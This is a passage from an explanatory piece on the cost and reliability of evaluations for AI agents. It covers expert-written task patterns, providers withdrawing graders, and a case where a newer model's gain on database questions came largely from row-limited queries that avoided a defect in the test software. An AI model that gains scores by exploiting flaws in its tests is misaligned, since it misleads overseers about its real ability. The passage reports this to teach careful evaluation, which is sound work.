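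Good checks also take expert time to write. Rana and Ivanov spent about 40 hours with ten practitioners, half on interviews and half on reviewing early tasks. This gave them 29 patterns of work, from which their software generated 300 tasks in 11 minutes. The 40 hours don't include the time engineers spent turning the patterns into programs. With this approach, a mistake needs to be fixed only once, and the software then regenerates every affected task.

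Changes by providers also create work. OpenAI is withdrawing its graders, along with the evaluation and fine-tuning services that use them, so teams that built a combined grader there will have to move it. Sun and colleagues warn that a judge can also change whenever its provider updates the model.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from January 2026, recommends evaluations because teams without them find problems only once the product is in use, and then fixing one failure creates others. But evaluations can also have faults, some of which appear only when someone reads the outputs. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how Buleandra, an Anthropic engineer, found that a newer model scored much better than an older one on database questions. Buleandra read the transcripts before reporting the gain. The newer model tended to limit how many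 rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the test software. After Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared.
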